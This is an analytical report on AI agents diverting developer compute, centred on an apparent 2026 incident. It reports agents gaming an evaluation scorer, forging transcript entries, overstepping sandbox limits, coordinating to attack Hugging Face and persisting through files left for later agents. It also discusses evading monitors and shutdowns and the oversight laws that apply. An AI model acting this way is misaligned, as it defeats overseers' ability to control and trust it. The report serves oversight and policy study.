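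Neither report gives the number of chips this took, but it can be roughly estimated from the number of agents. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents active on the board while the attack was gathering pace. At the 1.3 H100-equivalents per copy in the *AI 2027* compute forecast, those agents would need about 700 H100-equivalents, or a little less than 0.1% of OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025. The true number could be far lower, because one chip can serve several agents and agents often wait for their commands to finish.

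Because the runs were approved, the agents did not have to bypass a quota to use this compute. A billing record would have shown the large cyber evaluation that OpenAI had ordered.

The agents also pooled their budgets. One agent coordinated much of the work and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. It often made another agent a "recruiter". The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to use it on experiments that could ruin their own tasks but give the others useful information. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with the coordinator.

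Hundreds of agents coordinated within days, although no one at OpenAI had planned it. This weakens the objection, made against the first view, that copies of a model would struggle to act together. However, the agents' goal was narrow, and they sometimes duplicated work or came into conflict.

The agents' budget limits also had an effect. By the morning of 12 July, many of the runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. The attack had also produced little that helped with the tests, and activity against Hugging Face dropped sharply. The agents had lost much of their compute a week before OpenAI began stopping the tests, as one would expect if internal compute is rationed.

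On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. An agent can therefore still have influence after its session ends, if a later agent finds its files and continues its work.

On the same day, agents went beyond the compute OpenAI had assigned them. They gained control of a machine underneath their sandbox and administrator rights over a cluster in OpenAI's research environment. They then started several pods, the units in which a cluster runs programs, and responders shut down six of them. Agents also created new network equipment in OpenAI's cloud account.

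The agents seem to have gained little extra compute. OpenAI describes them using pods to try to read a machine's disk, not to run more copies of a model. It doesn't say whether the cluster had any AI chips. Rights like these could matter much more on a cluster with AI chips, because an administrator could start large jobs there.

Some of the compute belonged to other companies. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and started pods on its clusters. They also took over a program belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it to pass traffic to other systems. The agents gained access and information from these machines, but neither investigation describes agents using the machines to run models.

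### The delay before OpenAI stopped the tests

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs 68 days after the first note on the message board. It had several chances to act earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What came to light | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access | Its report describes no shutdown |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
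| 5 July | The package server had failed, and responders found that someone had taken it over | Took the server offline, rebuilt it and restarted tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

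A team at OpenAI saw the behaviour within about two weeks of the first note, but the company took nearly eight more weeks to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several signs. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or understand why the agents' communication mattered. It acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response.

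CyberScoop's *OpenAI* emphasises that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack, and that OpenAI regarded it as a failure of alignment as much as of security. In early July, responders treated the takeover of the server mainly as a security incident. They fixed the weaknesses they had found but let the tests continue with a model that had learned to look for others, so the alignment problem remained.

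Like Alibaba's firewall, OpenAI's tools reacted to side effects: scanning, a failed server and unusual account activity. None of the alerts came from a record of compute use. An agent that used its compute budget on a problem other than the one it was assigned, without causing side effects like these, would not trigger any of the alerts.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning might have detected the purpose of the activity. OpenAI already had such monitoring, but had focused it more on the coding agents its staff used than on research runs. The company has since expanded the monitoring and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what to look for, and the assessment concerns the July attack, not the notes in May.

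Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, more than five hours after the last alert at 12:03. In between, agents read 956 passwords, access keys and other secrets from the cloud storage where OpenAI kept them. They also took control of the machine running their sandbox and started the pods.

The agents also tampered with the records of their activity. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. These entries all appeared to be small tests, and the agents' reasoning indicated that the deception was aimed at the benchmark's automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied, although the steps that set up the deception remained visible in them. A developer that wants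 to know how an agent used its compute would be safer with a second record that the agent cannot write to.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many of the 198 were probably impossible. Agents that could not honestly solve their task looked for a way to make the scorer accept a false solution, and those that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

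The investigators disagree somewhat about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, because many had already found a way to produce the required answer but expected the scorer to detect the cheating. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was exploring what it could do. In all of these accounts, the agents wanted something that would help them with the evaluation.

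The agents' behaviour on 19 July fits this. That afternoon, agents had administrator rights over part of OpenAI's infrastructure, but the last event in OpenAI's timeline before responders began stopping the tests is an agent solving its assigned challenge. There is no sign that agents tried to reserve compute for later or start their own research project.

That is only partly reassuring, because the agents gathered resources to pass. They collected passwords, built shared tools and created 22 administrator accounts, all of which would also help a system with a more dangerous goal. Stix and colleagues' scenario starts similarly, with a system whose work goes better when it quietly gets around a rule. OpenAI found real examples in the research model's training, where agents sometimes earned rewards for going beyond their permitted tools. This behaviour became more common in one of the training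 runs that produced the model.

Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined anyway, partly because they generally tend to help other agents. More than 90% of the 533 agents active at the time quickly took part. One of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

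According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked for an outside review covering only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues, who conducted it, give a formal start date of 26 June but say that nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Their scope excluded the 19 July intrusion into OpenAI's own cluster, so OpenAI's account is the only evidence that agents took extra compute inside the company.

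The investigators also had to rely on AI. They spent roughly $400,000 in credits over six days having AI agents analyse the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Investigating what agents did with a small part of a developer's compute can therefore require a lot of compute and some trust in the models under investigation.

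### From training and tests to everyday work

Both incidents took place during training or testing, and OpenAI had deliberately removed some safeguards to measure what its models could do. An agent helping a researcher has different instructions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software from its products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

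Even a much lower rate of misbehavior could matter when a company runs many agents. If 2% of test agents misbehave and the rate falls 100-fold, one agent in 5,000 still does. A company running 30,000 agents at once, as Anthropic does on one internal platform, would then have about six misbehaving agents at any moment. The calculation is only illustrative, since most research tasks are not impossible hacking challenges. But agents doing research may also have permission to launch jobs on large numbers of chips, which the test agents did not have.

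The two cases mostly involve the misuse of compute that a developer had already assigned. Neither involves an agent that launched, ended or enlarged jobs beyond its instructions while helping staff. Developers may record such conduct in their risk reports or in system cards, which describe a model's tests and behaviour at release, so we cannot tell from these two cases how common it is. The table splits the OpenAI case into three parts because the answers differ between them.

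| | ROME | OpenAI's message boards | Attack on Hugging Face | Intrusion into OpenAI's cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose compute** | The developer's training servers | OpenAI's | OpenAI's, Hugging Face's and a Modal customer's | OpenAI's |
| **Assigned or taken** | Reportedly assigned to training and diverted to mining | Assigned to tasks and diverted to joint projects | Assigned compute diverted, and outside machines taken over | Extra access taken, including several pods |
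| **How long** | Unknown, but recurred over several runs | 12 May to 19 July, with an interruption | About three days, 11 to 13 July | Several hours on 19 July |
| **Who noticed first** | Alibaba Cloud's firewall | An OpenAI team, around 26 May | Hugging Face | OpenAI's security tool |
| **Apparent aim** | Disputed | To complete tasks, many of them impossible | To learn how to pass the test | To complete the test |

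## Whether a developer can take its compute back

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face lost their compute when their runs ended, and OpenAI began stopping the remaining tests a week later. An AI system that had rented servers under a false name would have been in a stronger position, because if one supplier found out and closed its account, it could take its money to another. A system using a developer's own compute keeps it only until the developer notices the misuse, decides to stop it and succeeds.

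Much of the dispute between the three views depends on how reliably developers can take their compute back. If this takes only hours, a misaligned system has little time to use even a large supply of free compute, and it would need money to continue elsewhere. If it takes months, or developers stop only some of the machines, the system might achieve its goal before they fully stop it.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

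OpenAI restricted or stopped parts of its own research several times between July and October 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down the container service used for training, then restored it with restrictions |
| 23–29 July | Shut down the family of research models behind most of the attack |
| 7 August | Restricted Astra to research environments with higher security |
| By 18 August | Completed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
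| 28 August | Restarted its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, which it had kept on hold |
| 20 September | Stopped a training run after an agent reached the internet, and later paused other work on its most capable models |
| 1 October | Resumed that work |

The container service appears to supply the sandboxes where models run code during training. Without it, a model can still produce text but can't run programs, so OpenAI could halt a whole class of agents before working out which ones had misbehaved. This also halted legitimate work, and OpenAI reports a sharp fall in the compute used for reinforcement learning while teams adapted to the new restrictions.

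OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that staff then reviewed the affected workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. By 18 August smaller training runs were under way, and Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued. The largest run stayed paused for another ten days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

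The September pause was wider. OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot. This happened 23 days after the largest run restarted. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI made after the July attack had proved insufficient.

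OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had ended that pause and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company says the pause lasted 11 days, counting from the incident itself, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI decided on the wider pause some time after the incident, so much of the affected work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

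### How quickly OpenAI noticed

OpenAI noticed the September escape far sooner than it noticed the message board. On 20 September, a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's incident responders still didn't know about the message board nearly two months after the first note.

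In the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, classifiers first inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text it produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. Hiding a training run in an approved job may not fit any of these categories, although reaching a forbidden website clearly does.

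OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute used by the work it covers. If agents were running on 10,000 chips, monitoring them would take about 2,000 more. A developer short of chips therefore has a reason to leave work that seems low-risk unmonitored, as OpenAI did with some training runs before the July attack.

Agents may also be able to avoid monitoring. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found an exploit in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes. In its own tests before it resumed training, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. A capable agent might exploit a more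 difficult one, and an agent doing secret research on its developer's machines wouldn't need the internet.

The agents in July and September did little to hide from people. It is unknown whether OpenAI would notice a system that hid its activity well, because a developer can report only the cases it has caught.

### Deciding on uncertain evidence

OpenAI had earlier warnings, but it took drastic measures in July only after agents had attacked another company and gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's own clusters.

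OpenAI acted earlier with Astra, restricting it on preliminary evidence of dangerous cyber capabilities although the model had played no part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

But the evidence was about what Astra could do, and OpenAI's safety policy already had a threshold for that. Signs that a model was using compute for its own ends would be harder to judge. An odd experiment could be a mistake, a misreading of the researcher's request or the beginning of something dangerous. The decision on Astra also came only 17 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, when its managers were presumably more cautious than usual.

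The September incident did much less damage than the July attack, yet OpenAI paused more work. Its safety case for the training run, a reasoned argument that the run was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The agent had done little more than send questions to a chatbot, but this proved the assumption wrong. OpenAI may have become more willing to stop work since July, but it hasn't yet faced a case where the evidence against a valuable model had a plausible innocent explanation and no harm had occurred.

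OpenAI's 30-minute rule is meant to settle some of these cases in advance by favouring a stop whenever there is doubt about a serious alert. The rule presumably applied on 20 September, but the response took much longer. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that staff were then confused about whether it should have stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a person had acknowledged the alert.

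Like OpenAI, Anthropic has stopped some of its own work, pausing its higher-risk training environments in 2026. But Axios reports that in February Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Without a firm commitment, a pause depends more on the judgement of managers at the time, who also have to consider what they would lose by falling behind.

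### Carrying out a shutdown

With a response as slow as the one on 20 September, the 64-chip job in the earlier example would have used up to about 180 chip-hours after the problem surfaced, instead of at most 64. That is still only about an eighth of what the agent had requested, so even a shutdown this slow would prevent most of the use once the monitor had found the problem.

A developer also has to find everything it wants to stop. By 23 July, staff reported that all workloads for the family of research models behind most of the attack had shut down. OpenAI says it then stopped all training and inference related to the main model and its derivatives on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint, a saved copy of a model from the same family.

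This checkpoint had little traffic, and OpenAI reports no misuse of it. But the company found it nine days after the shutdown began, though nobody is said to have hidden it. A system that had set up a rogue copy of itself would presumably give the copy a misleading name and keep its traffic low too.

Cancelling an agent's access can be harder than ending its session. On 19 July, agents regained administrator access to the package server by recovering its signing key, the secret the server uses to confirm that a credential is genuine. They could then forge administrator credentials whenever they needed them, so deleting a forged account would not have kept them out while the server still accepted that key.

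OpenAI then made the models themselves harder to run. It moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. After the September incident it also refused to resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead. A model can't start without its weights, even if chips are idle, so restricting access to them is a strong way to stop a known system, provided it hasn't already copied them elsewhere.

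### What suppliers can cut off

If OpenAI or Anthropic lost control of its clusters, it could turn to the cloud companies that own the machines. These companies can close the developer's account, block its network connections or turn off the machines, and the data centre's operator can cut the power. An agent with a developer's administrator password probably could not prevent this, because the cloud company controls the equipment the developer's software runs on.

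A single supplier can control a large share of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimates that one Amazon campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with Anthropic as its only or main user. That was about 40% of Anthropic's compute. But Amazon could not have turned off the machines that Anthropic rented from Google. An AI system running on several companies' hardware might keep running until each company had turned off its machines.

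Commercial contracts can also let suppliers take compute back. From early 2027, for example, SpaceX could use the 90-day notice term in its Colossus 1 deal with Anthropic to take back the whole data centre for any reason, including a better offer from someone else. The term would be useless in an emergency, because a 64-chip job could use about 138,000 chip-hours during the notice period. A right to suspend service immediately would help far more, if the contract includes one.

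Suppliers also can't easily detect misuse, because they can measure power and network traffic but can't easily tell whether the developer approved a particular training run. If they turned off machines by mistake, they would lose revenue and perhaps a customer. They are therefore most likely to act when the developer asks them to or when misuse has already harmed someone else.

### When research depends on the agents

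The main argument against relying on shutdowns is that they become more disruptive as agents do more of the work. At OpenAI's August ratio of 3.1 agent workdays to each human one, stopping all the agents would have cut the research organisation's total working time by about three-quarters. Before June, it would have cut less than half. An hour of an agent's time may be worth much less than an hour of a researcher's, but the potential loss still grew quickly over one summer. Managers might therefore wait for stronger evidence before ordering a shutdown, or exempt the systems they need most.

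In 2026 OpenAI acted even though doing so disrupted its research. The September pause covered both the training and internal use of its frontier models, so researchers apparently lost their most capable agents for several days. OpenAI says the security measures it took after the July attack brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Experts told Fortune that the compute for investigating the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Brockman put OpenAI's compute spending for 2026 at $50 billion, and at that rate the company would spend $15 million in less than three hours. Lost research time and the engineers' work on new safeguards probably cost much more than the investigation's compute.

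Both pauses were short, though, and OpenAI could switch some work to other models, as it did when it restricted Astra. A developer that suspected a flaw in all its capable models would have no substitute, and it might need months to find a fix. No developer has yet shown that it would stop its agents for that long.

A system that runs a developer's infrastructure could also influence the decision to take compute back. OpenAI expects its models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. A misaligned model in that role might dismiss an alert as false or exaggerate the damage a shutdown would do. OpenAI says people decide whether to pause a system, but they may increasingly have to rely on information that agents collect.

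How models behave in tests can affect a developer's decision to resume a run. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold in August partly because it wanted more evidence that its models were aligned. In one test, it gave models some of the hardest tasks from ExploitGym and left surrounding systems open to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break into those systems in 56% of tests, and that Astra never did. This is good evidence that Astra behaves better in such situations, unless Astra recognised the test. A misaligned system that wanted its compute back would have a strong reason to behave well when it knew it was being tested.

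Agents also helped to test the defences before OpenAI ended the September pause. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company used its strongest models to look for ways out of its new research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. OpenAI relied partly on the agents' reports to decide when it was safe to give models like them their compute back, and a misaligned agent could have withheld some of the weaknesses it found. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this happened, and the serious flaws the agents did report are some evidence that they were trying.

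## Who outside the developer can check how internal compute is used

Most of what outsiders know about compute inside OpenAI and Anthropic comes from the companies' own figures. Even the outside investigators who studied the Hugging Face attack relied mainly on data from OpenAI. Three American states and the European Union now have laws that cover a developer's internal use of its models. None of the state laws requires a developer to report how much compute its agents use, and the EU's rules come only slightly closer to requiring this.

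### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor of Illinois signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, in July 2026. It also takes effect in January 2027, but its rules on safety frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

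The three laws share much of their wording. Their main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each of these developers must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of the risk from internal use.

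| | Status in December 2026 | Who receives reports on internal use | How often | Where compute appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California** | In force | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Training threshold only |
| **New York** | Starts 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts | Training threshold only |
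| **Illinois** | Starts 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Training threshold only |
| **EU** | Duties for general-purpose models in force since August 2025 | EU regulators | Partly when a model's capabilities change materially | More training or inference compute can trigger a new evaluation |

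The training threshold determines which models a state law covers, but it doesn't limit how agents use chips afterwards. A secret training run on 0.1% of OpenAI's research compute at the end of 2025, about 870 H100-equivalents, would take almost two years at the chips' rated speed to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. With 1%, it would take a little over two months. A hidden copy of an existing frontier model would be covered no matter how few chips it used, because the original training run counts towards the total.

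The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The value of diverted compute would not reach $1 billion on its own, since even the 1% share is worth at most about $287 million a year at the prices given earlier. A developer would have to report the diversion because of what the agent might do with the compute.

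Developers must also report four kinds of "critical safety incidents", only one of which requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The agent in the earlier example, which understates a speed-up and secretly gains eight hours on 64 chips, has certainly deceived its developer. But the developer would have to judge whether gaining that much compute showed materially increased catastrophic risk, and could reasonably decide that it did not.

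California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours once they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. A short deadline is little help if nobody recognises the incident, and OpenAI took weeks to grasp the importance of its agents' message board.

The public will learn less than the states, because all three laws exempt the reports on internal use from public-records requests. Each state will publish an annual summary of incidents with the names removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

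An employee might also report unusual compute use. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers who are responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, but New York's law has no equivalent, as Kwon and Casper point out. The researcher whose quota a strange compute job uses is the person most likely to notice it, and may not have such a role. General whistleblower laws in California and Illinois still cover other employees, but a researcher would first have to realise that an odd experiment might be a legal matter.

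### Where internal use escapes the rules

In January 2026, before Illinois acted, Kwon and Casper compared the California, New York and EU rules with a proposed federal law. They found gaps in what systems the rules cover, when developers must reassess them and what regulators can find out.

The first gap exists partly because neither California's law nor New York's defines "extensive" use. Both require a developer's framework to describe how it reviews risks before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company. Thirty thousand agents working at once would surely count as extensive use. It is less clear whether the law covers the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because the agents involved were in tests, which a developer might not regard as extensive use.

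The EU AI Act probably covers internal deployment. It applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and a general-purpose model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into such a system. The Act exempts systems made solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption shouldn't apply to AI systems that speed up the development of commercial models, but the limits of the exemption are untested.

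The second gap is that internal systems change between reports. Kwon and Casper describe a system that its developer assesses in January and then fine-tunes and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change seemed important enough to disclose. Compute can grow in the same way. If a team raised its agents' compute quota by 5% a week, the agents would have about 80% more after 12 weeks.

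The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer than any of the other rules to covering the compute that internal agents use. It requires new evaluations when a model's training compute, inference compute, tools or permissions change materially. But the developer decides which changes are material, and it can only consider compute it knows about. A training run hidden from the developer would therefore not lead to a new evaluation, though an approved increase in an agent's inference budget could.

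The third gap is the hardest to close because a model used only internally leaves almost no evidence for outsiders to examine, such as the user reports and independent tests available for a model sold to customers. California and New York receive summaries without the underlying data and cannot independently check them. For a model used only internally, EU regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the developer's safety processes, because the detailed report on a model is due only when it goes on the market.

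The federal bill would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights. But officials would have to know which company to ask, and they might never notice one that used a powerful model only internally.

### What the Illinois audits could find

Illinois is the first state to address verification. From 2028, its law will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

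The auditor can see whatever is reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, and must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. If the developer had promised in its framework that a person would approve every agent job larger than 64 chips, the auditor could sample large jobs and look for the approvals. If the framework set no limit on agents' compute, the auditor would have no promise to compare the records with. The Illinois General Assembly also made developers liable to a civil fine for breaking their own frameworks, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise little.

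The fines are small. California caps them at $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois cap them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By comparison, Anthropic spent $1 million on short-notice compute about every 27 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A critical audit might worry a developer more than a fine, particularly if the developer has to explain the audit to shareholders.

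### What researchers want developers to report

The state laws leave developers a lot of freedom over what their summaries contain. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose a common standard for reports that would satisfy the California, New York and EU rules. Under this standard, a developer would write a report whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that this use was safe.

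The timing matters because a model can do a lot of work before its release. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview in-house for at least six weeks before announcing it, about half the interval between quarterly reports. Maheshwari and colleagues also suggest that the reports can generally be limited to the most capable or riskiest internal model. Such a report might miss an agent that misuses compute while running on an older model.

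*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes disclosures about capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Figures on compute fit most naturally under usage, where a developer could report how many agents it ran and how much compute they used. Under safety mitigations, it could report how much of that activity its monitors covered. Together, these figures would show how much compute agents had used without monitoring, but not whether they had misused it.

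*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI systems have taken over AI research. Some could be much more useful than others for detecting stolen compute, though none was designed for that purpose.

| Metric | What it measures | What it could reveal about unaccounted compute |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of all spending on AI research | Nothing, if the agent uses chips the developer already pays for |
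| Distribution of compute | How much compute goes to each research activity | Jobs that fit no known activity, but not jobs hidden inside approved ones |
| Permission lists | What agents may do, and how much human approval each action needs | How much compute agents may use without asking |
| Subversion incidents | The number and severity of attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Cases that someone has already detected |
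| Researchers' time | How staff divide their hours, including time spent on oversight | How much checking people have time to do |
| Oversight tests | How often controls catch an AI system told to subvert research | Roughly how much misuse goes undetected |

Capital share is easy to calculate but almost useless for checking how internal compute is used. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on compute for research and $2 billion on everything else, so compute makes up 83.33% of the total. If an agent diverts some of the chips, the bill and the percentage stay the same. Even if the agent secretly ordered another $15 million of cloud capacity, the share would rise only to 83.35%.

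A breakdown of compute by activity would be more useful if the developer compared it with the total on its suppliers' bills. The developer would need to explain any chips it was billed for but could not assign to an activity. An agent inside the company could not easily alter another company's bill. But the comparison would miss a training run hidden in an approved experiment, because the run's compute would be assigned to that experiment and the totals would still match.

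Developers have published little about what their agents may do without approval, so permission lists would fill one of the largest gaps in the public evidence. A list might show, for example, that an agent can start jobs on up to 64 chips but needs a person's approval for anything larger. It would not show what an agent could reach with a stolen password.

A count of subversion incidents is harder to interpret, since a rising number could mean that agents are behaving worse or that monitors are improving. Chan and colleagues also note that developers would first have to define a subversion incident and build the tools to detect one.

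Oversight tests would help estimate how many unapproved jobs go unnoticed. Suppose testers told agents to hide 200 unapproved jobs on a research cluster and the developer's controls caught 180 of them, or 90%. If the same controls caught nine real cases in the same period, there were probably about ten in total, one of which went unnoticed. The estimate would be too low if a misaligned agent hid its jobs better than the testers' agents did. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of such tests as low to moderate, because the developer needs a realistic copy of its research systems where the tests can't do damage.

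Developers could start with permission lists and records of researchers' time, which Chan and colleagues consider among the easiest oversight metrics to collect. For governments, they recommend confidential reporting of subversion incidents, the distribution of compute and capital share, possibly as industry-wide totals. These totals would reveal less about any one company's plans, but they could also hide that most incidents came from a single developer.

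### The case for secrecy

Developers have competitive reasons not to publish detailed compute data. A competitor that saw research compute moving into one large training run could guess that a new model was coming. A breakdown by activity would also show which research ideas a company thought were worth the most chips.

Publishing details about permissions and monitoring could also help intruders and misaligned agents, for example by revealing which agents can launch large jobs without approval. If a developer disclosed that its monitors ignored jobs using fewer than 16 chips, a misaligned agent that read the report could keep its jobs below that size. The California Legislature gave a similar reason for keeping reports confidential, finding that they could contain information that would threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

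These are better arguments against publication than against outside checks. An auditor bound by confidentiality could examine the scheduler's records and publish only a conclusion, such as the share of sampled jobs that lacked a proper approval. Developers can also safely publish some figures without the totals behind them, such as OpenAI's percentages for Astra-class models.

An auditor's chance of finding unapproved jobs depends on how much work the developer lets them do. Suppose one job in every 1,000 is unapproved. A random sample of 300 jobs would have about a 26% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 3,000 about a 95% chance. At half an hour per job, the larger sample would take one person about nine months. The auditor would also have to recognise the unapproved job, which might look like a normal experiment.

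AI systems could do much of this reading, but Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and forbid them to copy material or take notes. Auditors under these restrictions would need the developer to provide the AI tools, so they would rely on the developer's models to help check its models, as the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack did.

### Evaluators inside the company

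In some other industries, inspectors do more than visit once a year. Kwon and Casper point out that the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, with real-time access to monitoring data. An evaluator with similar access to a developer's clusters could investigate an unusual job while it was still running and ask the researcher what it was for.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for something like this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. It is not yet clear what these pledges have changed, or whether the evaluators will see records of compute use. Unlike the Illinois audits, the arrangement is voluntary, so a developer could limit the evaluators' access or end it.

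OpenAI's dealings with METR and Redwood Research give some idea of what evaluators could contribute. The two organisations found a gap in monitoring that a count of past incidents would have revealed only if an agent had used the gap and someone had noticed.
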